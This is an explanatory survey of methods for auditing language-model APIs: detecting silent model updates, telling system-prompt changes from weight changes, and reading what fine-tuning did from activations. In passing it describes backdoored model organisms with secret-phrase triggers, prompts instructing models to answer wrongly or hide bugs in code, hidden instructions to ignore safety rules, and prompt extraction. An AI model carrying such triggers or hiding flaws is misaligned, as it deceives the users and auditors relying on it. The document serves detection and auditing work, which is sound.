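Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could query through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% did. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* works without log probabilities. It uses prompts called border inputs, for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely next token. This makes the sampled token extremely sensitive to changes in the model.

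The softmax explains why ties matter. If only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by *d*, the first has probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*))

Suppose the tokens are tied, so *d* = 0 and *p* = 50%, and a small update raises *d* to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises to 50.5%, which would be hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. If the first token had led by 1 before the update, its probability at a temperature of 0.01 would have been almost 100% both before and after.

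Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For two tokens and a small change δ in the gap between them, the squared ratio of signal to noise in one reply is

*p*(1 − *p*)δ²/*T*²

As the temperature falls, 1/*T*² grows without limit. If a prompt has a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one quarter, so the ratio also grows without limit. Otherwise, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially and the ratio goes to zero. Prompts with a tie therefore become excellent detectors at low temperature, while the rest become useless.

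Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision and varying server load make near-ties behave like exact ones. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose replies do not all start with the same token. On most commercial endpoints this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collects three new replies to each.

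The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. Suppose two tokens each appeared in half the reference replies to every prompt. If the updated model always returns just one of the two for each prompt, the three new replies to each prompt will be identical and the average distance will be 0.5. An unchanged model would give three identical replies to one prompt a quarter of the time, but it would do so for all five prompts in only about one test in a thousand.

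On a larger collection of altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The next best method without log probabilities, a version of equality testing at temperature zero, reached only 0.61 at the same cost. Reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year, which is the basis for the claim that border inputs cost one thirtieth as much. Testing with border inputs detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

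Border inputs are specific to a model, so the auditor has to find new ones after a large change. Of 131 endpoints tested, 22% yielded none. The auditor also has to be able to set the temperature, which OpenAI doesn't allow for GPT-6 Astra. A temperature of exactly zero seems to be a special case. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many providers' endpoints behave differently at zero than the trend at ever lower temperatures would predict, and has no explanation. An auditor who collected the reference samples at zero and later samples at 0.001 might therefore mistake the effect of the different temperature for a change in the model.

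### Monitoring live endpoints

An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year for an endpoint that never changed, a problem known as multiple comparisons. When Chauvin and colleagues applied log probability tracking to real services, they used a much stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the next and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

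They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four were on open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability because the published weights do not change. However, most of the endpoints served open-weight models. The three changes on closed models appear to be two at Azure and one at xAI, with none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. If all the Azure, xAI and OpenAI endpoints served closed models, each closed-model endpoint changed at a rate of about once every four years, compared with about once a year for each open-weight endpoint. This is still a large difference, but it rests on only three changes to closed models.

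xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or what caused them. The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely but probably also hid many smaller changes.

Chauvin and colleagues tested border inputs by monitoring 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. The one confirmed change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company announced that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept using the old name.

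Such confirmation is rare because providers publish little. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers disclose after release. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None let outsiders verify that the model behind the API was the one in the developer's published safety evaluations. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage independent tests.

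*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) handles repeated testing differently, by accumulating evidence from one test to the next. The method is mathematically equivalent to a gambler betting, at fair odds, that something has changed. If nothing has, the gambler's money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches twenty times the stake is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. The system sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the replies to vectors, and compares them with a baseline. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version, new serving software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

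### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted reference

Monitoring over time cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start. To detect such a fault, the auditor needs a trusted reference, as in the audit of the Llama endpoints. The rank-based uniformity test uses a local copy of an open-weight model as its reference and needs only one API reply per prompt.

For each prompt, the local copy writes 100 replies. The test scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are to the local model. If a token was the model's third choice, its rank is 3, and the score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The test then finds where the API's reply falls among the local ones:

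*r* = (local replies with a lower score + *U* × local replies with the same score) / 100

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is another draw from the same distribution, and over many prompts *r* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API runs a model that gives more unusual replies, too many values of *r* fall near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, measures how far the values depart from an even spread.

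*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports that its test, using 100 prompts from real conversations, had 86% to 90% power to detect hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, compared with 75% to 82% for equality testing. These figures are averages over every possible share of affected requests. Both tests were nearly useless for detecting 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

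Equality testing flagged Hugging Face's commercial Mistral endpoint every time, while the rank-based test seldom did. The endpoint omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Almost no characters then matched under the Hamming kernel, which compares text position by position. After the experimenters restored the space, equality testing flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

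The rank-based test uses ordinary questions partly because a provider could recognize unusual test queries and treat them differently. The same could happen with any of these methods, and a finding of no change applies only to the requests the auditor sent.

Work from the second half of 2026 has made such comparisons cheap for closed models too, with the developer's own API as the reference. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, color or city, in four languages. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. When Bruckner used the answers to check whether an endpoint was serving the advertised model, the equal error rate, at which the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts other models, was 7.3%. In ten of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the two providers differed by as much as different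 models do.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the answer counts with a stored reference. They use a chi-squared test for each question and a rule for combining the five p-values. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For four models they studied closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time when the endpoint served either the claimed model or one of 15 others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a gateway diverts only some requests, and estimates what share it diverts.

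### What an alarm leaves open

Chauvin and colleagues state that their test "does not distinguish between infrastructure changes and model updates". They consider this a minor fault, because any systematic change can affect a customer's software and ought to be disclosed, but it seriously limits the test's use for diagnosis. *S* measures only how far the log probabilities after "x" moved, and these depend on the weights, the system prompt and the serving stack. The raw numbers are occasionally more informative. On one endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

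Other tests also detect changes without identifying their cause. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system reported a change in the model Kimi K2 at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier. The alarm was correct, but an auditor who inferred new weights from it would have been wrong. Miao and colleagues measured the problem directly by keeping the model fixed and changing its settings, and found that sensitivity varied by model. Their test flagged GPT-6 Sol in all 100 audits when they gave it a neutral persona or a long, irrelevant introduction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time with small changes such as "helpful assistant" instructions.

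These tests also detect changes only in the endpoint they query. Grok's antisemitic posts, GPT-4o's flattery and the Claude Code faults of 2026 all arose in products and, as far as is known, not in the companies' APIs, so an hourly test of those APIs would have missed them. The serving bugs of August 2025 did reach Anthropic's API, but that API was not returning log probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025. Tests using border inputs don't need log probabilities, but only two or three of the 15 replies in each test would have come from the wrong servers, even at the peak of the misrouting.

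A test can point to a cause if the auditor deliberately varies one component. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies this method to reasoning effort in relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could lower the effort a customer has paid for. The auditor sends each problem twice in random order, once at the paid effort and once at a lower one, and scores both answers. If the relay treats the two requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the paid-effort answer would score higher seven times in a row with probability (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. A long run of higher scores at the paid effort therefore shows that the effort setting has an effect.

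The test compares the service only with itself, so the auditor needs no reference model, and a new system prompt or hardware change affects both answers equally. Zhang and colleagues could certify 20 of 27 models, with as few as 14 requests. In a controlled trial, 3.7% of the services that secretly lowered the effort passed. Six of seven commercial relays failed for at least one model. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because extra effort does not always improve the answers enough to measure. For one model, extra effort raised accuracy on the same kind of problem by anywhere from 7 to 26 percentage points across four dates.

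An auditor could adapt this design to detect a change in a default setting. The auditor would send each problem twice, once with the effort unset and once with it set to high. While the default was high, neither set of answers should win more often. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default to medium in March 2026, the high-effort answers should have won more often, provided the auditor used Claude Code rather than the API. Anthropic had found medium effort only slightly worse on most tasks, so the auditor would have needed hard problems or many pairs of answers.

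## Telling a new system prompt from new weights by outputs alone

In August 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT had begun to swear in ordinary conversations. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, relaying a report by Business Insider, mentions a recipe that used an expletive to describe sliced green onions. The surge began at roughly the same time as GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 as the default model for free users, a switch OpenAI announced on August 6, according to Sina's *OpenAI：免费版升级为GPT-5.6 Luna，付费版模型强化* (2026). The company declined to comment on the swearing and does not appear to have explained it since. In November, the testing company Vals reported that some models swear when a task goes badly. According to Wilton's *Sweary AI* (2026), they did so only in records of their internal working, so this finding doesn't explain the replies users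 saw.

The new weights are the most obvious explanation, but other things changed too. *OpenAI annonce que GPT-5.6 Luna devient le modèle par défaut* reports that free users also got a button for deeper reasoning, and OpenAI could have rewritten the system prompt on the same day. Some users thought ChatGPT was copying their language. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* points to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which the company updated that week. Under the Model Spec, models avoid profanity by default, but the context can override this. A published document can affect a chatbot only through training or instructions, so this explanation doesn't settle whether the change was in the weights or the system prompt.

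### What outsiders could have tested

Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans got a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If they also saw more swearing, Luna's weights could not be the whole explanation. Outsiders could also have sent the same casual conversations to GPT-5.5 and Luna through the API, with no system prompt, and counted the swear words. More swearing from Luna would have suggested that the weights were responsible, while equal rates would have suggested that the app was. The test would have needed two versions of each conversation, one in which the user swears mildly and one in which the user doesn't, because the two models might differ only in how readily they copy the user. If the rate had, hypothetically, risen from 0.1% to 1% of conversations, the test would have needed about 1,100 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

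*GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum about a different habit, shows how such a comparison can go wrong. The poster suspected that instructions from a long fiction project had influenced the model, so they sensibly tested it with a minimal prompt asking for six unrelated scenes. But the older GPT models ran on the comparison site Arena and GPT-5.6 ran in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's system prompt or memory could have caused the difference.

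### Prompt Detective

In 2025, Levin and colleagues proposed Prompt Detective, a test for whether a service uses a particular system prompt, such as one copied from a competitor. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes the test's steps and uses it to look for political or religious steering.

The auditor chooses *n* questions and collects *k* replies to each from the target service, then collects as many from a reference model that runs with the candidate prompt. A separate program converts each reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the embeddings of each group, which gives two vectors μ₁ and μ₂, and computes their cosine similarity:

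*s* = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

A permutation test then shows how low *s* could fall by chance. It shuffles replies between the two groups one question at a time, so both groups always cover the same subjects. If *s* is lower than nearly all the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

Kröger and Barkett tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 with pairs of prompts they had written. One prompt in a pair might say only that the model was a helpful assistant, while the other added that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. In a harder version, the second prompt described the model as a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this, and the test questions were about politics in general. Another experiment used Grok 4's real system prompt. Across all experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised a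 false alarm for 5 of 196 unchanged ones. Accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on the model and experiment.

These results assume that the model itself is fixed, as Kröger and Barkett state. If the weights may also have changed, a low p-value can't be attributed to the prompt. The test is more useful for diagnosis when it finds no difference. If the provider still serves the old model under its own name and lets customers set the system prompt, the auditor can run the old model with the suspected new prompt and compare its replies with those of the updated chatbot. If the test finds no difference across many replies, the new prompt is probably enough to explain the change.

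Telling a new system prompt from new weights by outputs alone requires a candidate prompt. Auditors sometimes obtain one through prompt extraction, which means getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. The extracted text may be incomplete or invented.

Averaging also hides some changes. A swear word in one reply out of a hundred would barely move the average embedding, so counting swear words would have worked better for the August episode. A prompt that made some replies warmer and others colder could leave the average unchanged.

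### Agents as pairs of model and prompt

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) define a chatbot as a pair (*m*, *p*) of a base model *m* and a system prompt *p*, and try to identify each part from ordinary conversation. They combined six base models with 40 prompts, made up of 20 originals and 20 variants of five of those originals. A small Qwen model, which they call the detective, chatted with every combination about 70 subjects, mostly customer service and negotiation, producing 240,000 transcripts.

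A simple classifier that used word frequencies, punctuation and sentence length identified the right base model 98% of the time. It distinguished even the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy. Prompts were harder to identify. The classifier chose correctly between two possible prompts 91% of the time on average, but with many candidates even a fine-tuned language model barely exceeded 63%. Accuracy was nearly 99% when distinguishing a prompt from a short summary of it, but fell below 80% when the variant was a paraphrase.

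The 98% figure may overstate how well the method detects new weights. The six models were quite distinct, whereas an unannounced update would often produce a lightly fine-tuned copy of the old model. White and colleagues kept some prompts out of training in their work on unseen prompts, but they describe only ordinary cross-validation for identifying base models. Every test prompt had therefore probably appeared in the classifier's training data, and the classifier might be less accurate on a new one.

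Operators change their prompts too often for anyone to collect the thousand or so labeled conversations that each combination needs. White and colleagues therefore trained a second system that compares two conversations and estimates whether the same agent took part in both. On prompts absent from its training data, its AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. They also tested it on the chatbots of five airlines, after removing the airlines' names, altering the flight details and deleting each chatbot's first message, and its AUC was 0.93.

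This second system is less useful for checking a suspect endpoint because it counts two agents as different if either the model or the prompt differs, and it doesn't indicate which. The airline test could not have shown which one differed either, because the airlines disclose neither their models nor their prompts.

### The logit-space signature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found a trace in the numbers behind the replies that no prompt can alter. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, start from the last step of a typical language model. The earlier layers reduce everything the model has read to a vector *h* of *d* numbers. The last layer, a matrix *W*, converts this vector to logits for all *v* tokens in the vocabulary:

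ℓ = *Wh*

Since *v* is usually much larger than *d*, the logits can't take arbitrary values. They always lie in a *d*-dimensional space fixed by *W*. Finlayson and colleagues call this space the model's image. The system prompt and the user's question affect *h*, so they can move the logits within the image but not out of it.

For example, a hypothetical model could have three tokens, *d* = 1, and the column (1, 2, −3) as *W*. Every set of logits would then be a multiple of that column, so all of them would lie on one line.

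| Change | Logits | On the original line? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 1.0, −1.5 | Yes |
| New system prompt | 0.3, 0.6, −0.9 | Yes |
| New weights in the earlier layers | 0.8, 1.6, −2.4 | Yes |
| New last layer | 0.5, 0.5, −1.0 | No |

An API returns log probabilities, which differ from logits only by a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the average from each list removes this constant. To map the model's space, the auditor collects full lists of log probabilities until every new one is a linear combination of those already collected. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues needed fewer than 6,000 lists. Their measurements gave a dimension of 4,600 to 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because designers normally choose powers of two and faulty responses can only raise the estimate.

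If both the logits and the space change, the last layer has new weights or a different model is answering. You can't tell from the signature whether the prompt changed too. If the logits change but the space doesn't, Finlayson and colleagues conclude that either a hidden prompt has changed or the provider has fine-tuned only part of the model. Changes to memory or retrieved documents could also explain this result, because they act through *h*, as could a change in temperature, which multiplies all the logits by the same factor.

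If the space has changed, an edit to the prompt can't be the whole explanation. But a provider could also train a model to behave considerably differently without changing the space, because the usual forms of LoRA leave the last layer alone. If LoRA did alter the last layer, Finlayson and colleagues think an auditor might recognize its characteristic small change, but they leave the method to future work. Their evidence on updates comes from Pythia-70M, a small open model with many saved checkpoints. The logits from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it.

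Few auditors can still use this method on a leading closed model. It needs logit bias, an option that raises the scores of chosen tokens, and it is far cheaper if the API also returns log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of mapping a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo at roughly $400 to $2,700 with log probabilities and $16,000 without. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered log probabilities, and only for a few models. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra does not return them. Some endpoints for open-weight models do, but the auditor would have to check that they also offer logit bias. The ChatGPT app provides neither, so an auditor could not have used the signature on the chatbot that was swearing.

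### Pairing two tests

An auditor who can see only the chatbot's text output can run two tests, one that is sensitive to small changes in the prompt and one that mostly isn't. If only the sensitive test detects a change, the prompt is the more likely cause. If both detect a change, new weights become more likely.

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) introduces a method called QueRE. After a model answers a question, QueRE asks it about 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it can explain its answer. A linear classifier takes the model's probability of answering "yes" to each follow-up as input. If an API doesn't provide these probabilities, estimating them by repeated sampling works nearly as well.

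Sam and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the instruction "You are a helpful and cautious assistant" and used a classifier to try to tell its outputs from those of the same model without the instruction. The classifier was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. They also trained a classifier to tell GPT-3.5 from GPT-4o-mini when neither had a system prompt, then tested it after giving both models the cautious instruction. It was still right 98% of the time.

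The contrast is striking, but it comes from one mild sentence and two very different models. QueRE detected prompts that told the models to answer wrongly or to hide bugs in code with 87% to 100% accuracy. It also distinguished full-precision Llama models from quantized versions almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, so a change in the serving stack could look like new weights. The method apparently responds to how much a change affects the model's answers about itself, regardless of which component changed.

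In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a habit that prompts affect less. They used the preferences that tool-calling models have among tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names. The test presents 20 such choices, 50 times each, with the tools in random order and their descriptions matched in length. It then adds up the squared differences between how often the old and new versions chose each tool. If the old version chose three calendars 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and the new version chose them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time, that choice contributes 0.09 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.18 before the test adjusts for the number of choices. A permutation test determines whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

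This test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and reported no difference when it compared a model with itself. The pool included three Hermes models, made by applying one fine-tuning recipe to different base models. Each remained closer to its own base than to the other two, but the test could tell it from that base. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models without changing their weights, the tool test wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time. Model equality testing did so 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53%. Those high rates are a flaw when the goal is to identify a model, but they make the text tests useful alongside the tool test, because they often detect prompt changes that the tool test usually misses.

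| Tool test | Text test | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change large enough to detect |
| No alarm | Alarm | New prompt, formatting or sampling settings, or a slight change in weights |
| Alarm | Alarm | New weights, a different model or a prompt that affects tool choice |
| Alarm | No alarm | A change confined to tool use, or a false alarm |

The strength of an alarm as evidence of new weights depends on how often providers make each kind of change. Suppose they edit prompts ten times as often as they replace weights, and the tool test always detects new weights. For every ten prompt edits and one change in weights, the test raises an average of 0.7 false alarms and one correct alarm. The probability that an alarm is correct is then 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59%. Repeating the test would not help much if the same prompt is distorting the model's choice of tools, but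 adding a second test based on a different behavior would.

A negative result from the tool test is also ambiguous. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes telling two models apart from noticing drift within one named model, and points out that methods for the first pool many observations to average out variation within a model. This averaging may hide a small update to the weights. A prompt that recommends particular tools, as an agent's prompt may well do, could cause the opposite mistake, making a change of prompt look like new weights.

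Wang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to commercial endpoints and checked the disagreements against token counts. APIs commonly report how many input tokens they processed, so a count too high for the auditor's message alone suggests that the provider has added text. An auditor could send the same message every day and record the count. If it rose by 40 overnight, a longer hidden prompt would be the natural explanation, though a new tokenizer or chat format could also change it.

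Even a perfect pair of tests would not have revealed what caused the swearing in August. OpenAI had announced the new model, so everyone already knew that the weights had changed, but not whether the new weights caused the swearing. Finding out requires swapping models and prompts and measuring swearing under each combination.

### When training imitates a prompt

Context distillation limits all these methods because it trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would have behaved with one. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the same model is both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees the prompt. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) traces the idea to work published in 2021 and 2022.

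*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) presents a version in which the student writes replies without the prompt and training then adjusts its weights θ to reduce

KL( P(*y* | *x*; θ) ‖ P(*y* | *s*, *x*; teacher) )

Here *s* is the prompt and *x* is the user's message. The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution of replies is from the teacher's, and it is zero when the two are identical. The prompt can be an ordinary set of operator instructions, like the system prompts used in *When Context Returns* (2026). A company might train its instructions into the weights so that the model doesn't have to process them with every request.

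Suppose one provider adds a prompt to an old model and another trains the effect of that prompt into new weights. If the training succeeded completely, the two chatbots would give every reply with the same probability, and no number of questions could reveal which was which. The training doesn't even have to be perfect. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two chatbots' replies to any question the auditor asks. After *n* replies, for any test whatever,

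P(false alarm) + P(missed change) ≥ 1 − *n*ε

where each chatbot in turn plays the part of the unchanged one. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 replies, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, and guessing without asking anything would give 1.

Real training will rarely match the teacher this closely on every subject, because it covers only some of the questions that people might ask. Unusual questions therefore give the auditor the best chance of finding a difference. The logit space could also reveal the training, unless the provider left the last layer unchanged. But an auditor who finds no difference can't conclude that the weights stayed the same.

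A model's weights can also accidentally produce behavior that looks like the effect of a system prompt. GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins after OpenAI had retired the Nerdy prompt, so an outsider who compared only the replies might have concluded that the old instructions were still in place. Someone with both checkpoints could compare the files and immediately see that the weights had changed.

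## Reading what fine-tuning did from weights and activations

An insider who holds both checkpoints can start by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which takes minutes. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and finding two different files with the same string is practically impossible.

If the old and new weights have the same hash, the change in behavior came from somewhere else, such as the prompt, retrieval, sampling settings or the serving stack. In the GPT-4o episode, matching hashes would have confirmed that the weights stayed the same while OpenAI patched the prompt. The auditor has to hash the weights the servers have loaded, because an archived file may not be the one in use. A LoRA update is often stored in a small separate file, so the main file's hash can match even though the model has changed.

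Different hashes prove less than matching ones. Flipping one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, so the hash doesn't show how much has changed. Saving the same numbers in another format also changes the hash. The auditor should therefore load both checkpoints and compare them matrix by matrix. Even a real difference in the weights may have nothing to do with the change in behavior, for instance if the operator edited the prompt on the same day. A component swap would show whether the weights were responsible.

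### Why the size of a weight change says little

An auditor might next measure how far the weights moved:

relative change = |θ₁ − θ₀| / |θ₀|

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The result is usually small for fine-tuning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), training a new adapter (added weights, as in LoRA) changed the weights by about 0.4% in one experiment and 0.6% in another.

The direction of a weight update matters at least as much as its size. A token's logit is *w* · *h*, where *w* is the token's row of the last layer's weights and *h* is the vector that layer receives. If training adds δ to *w*, the logit changes by δ · *h*. The change is largest, at |δ||*h*|, when δ points the same way as *h*. When δ points in a random direction, the change is typically about |δ||*h*|/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in *w*. With *d* = 4,096, a random update typically changes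 the logit about 64 times less than an update of the same size along *h*.

The effect also depends on the input text. A rank-1 update, the smallest kind of LoRA update, adds the product of one column *b* and one row *a* to a weight matrix. It changes the matrix's output for an activation *x* by *b*(*a* · *x*), which is zero when *x* is perpendicular to *a*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an update takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Yet Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used rank-1 updates to teach models to bring up a subject such as basketball after a secret phrase and answer normally without it. By contrast, quantization alters almost every weight but often barely changes the replies.

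### Activation differences on unrelated text

Comparing the activations of the two checkpoints is more informative. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that they can reveal the subject of fine-tuning even on text that has nothing to do with it. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both checkpoints on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions *j*, it subtracts the old activation at the middle layer from the new one and averages over the samples:

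δ̄ⱼ = average of [*h*ⱼ(new) − *h*ⱼ(old)]

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and that the differences on three texts are (0.3, 1.1), (−0.2, 0.9) and (−0.1, 1.0). Their average is (0, 1). The differences in the first number vary with the text and cancel out, while those in the second remain because the new checkpoint adds about 1 to it on every text.

The next step is to turn this vector into words. One technique, the logit lens, treats δ̄ as if it were the final vector *h*, applies the last layer to it, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. Another, Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of δ̄ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and records which word the model produces. Patchscope worked better. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". For one that had acquired a preference for cats from training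 only on lists of numbers, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An auditor can also use the same vector to steer the new checkpoint. While the model writes a reply, the auditor adds αδ̄ to its activations at every token, using the largest α that leaves the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model began with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Steered replies generally resembled the fine-tuning data far more than ordinary replies did, so they can give an auditor who has never seen that data an idea of what it looked like.

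### An agent with and without the clues

Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 models with planted behaviors, which researchers call model organisms. These were fine-tuned from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them misbehave more generally. Another six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model.

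An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. In some runs, it received the decoded tokens and the steered replies as clues. In the others, it could only chat, with each prompt going to both the old and the new checkpoint. A second language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
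|---|---|---|---|
| With clues | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With clues | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% was measured against a low standard. For the models with false facts, a grade of 2 required the agent to identify only the general subject, such as cake baking, while higher grades required details, such as the false oven temperature. The agent usually found the subject but missed most of the details.

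Later methods decode the difference in other ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) estimates what a difference at a middle layer would become by the final layer, and decodes that estimate. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates the difference into sentences. This second method named the secret word for most of the models that played the guessing game, but did worse than the Activation Difference Lens on the models trained on bad advice.

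### What happens when ordinary data is mixed in

The trace appears to be a kind of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by representing cakes all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring the old value of the activations along δ̄ and leaving everything else new:

*h̃* = *h*(new) − *P*[*h*(new) − *h*(old)]

Here *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. This component swap inside the model made the new checkpoints worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as expected. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary text, so the constant representation of the subject had been making those predictions worse. Gemma's result on ordinary text was no different from a control's.

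If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The experimenters kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added ordinary text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the subject weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2.

The small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when it trained on the mixture, which could partly explain why its trace weakened. The mixture reduced learning much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, but their traces weakened too. An auditor could therefore find little trace of a behavior in a model's activation differences even when the model had learned it quite well.

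In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) got better results with mixed data by comparing logits. They run both checkpoints on 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits increased most from the old checkpoint to the new one. The tokens listed most often are the clues. A token can be listed even if it is still far too unlikely for the model to write, so the method can find effects that sampled replies would not show. At every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, it found more relevant tokens than the activation method and led the agent to better conclusions.

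It can also separate subjects by grouping tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

### Adapters that describe a weight change

Decoded tokens still leave the auditor to guess the behavior. Goel and colleagues train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own change in words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, begins with an original model θ₀ and creates many fine-tuned versions θ₀ + Δᵢ, each with a known description *y*ᵢ. It then trains one adapter *A* to minimize the average of

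−log P(*y*ᵢ | *q*; θ₀ + Δᵢ + *A*)

where *q* is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The question and the adapter are the same for every version while the right answer differs, so the adapter can succeed only by drawing on Δᵢ. The auditor then adds *A* to a new fine-tuned version of the same original model and asks the question.

For the main experiment, the researchers made 4,760 versions, each with its own hidden subject. Each version brought up its subject only when the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the average grade for Qwen3-4B was 4.76.

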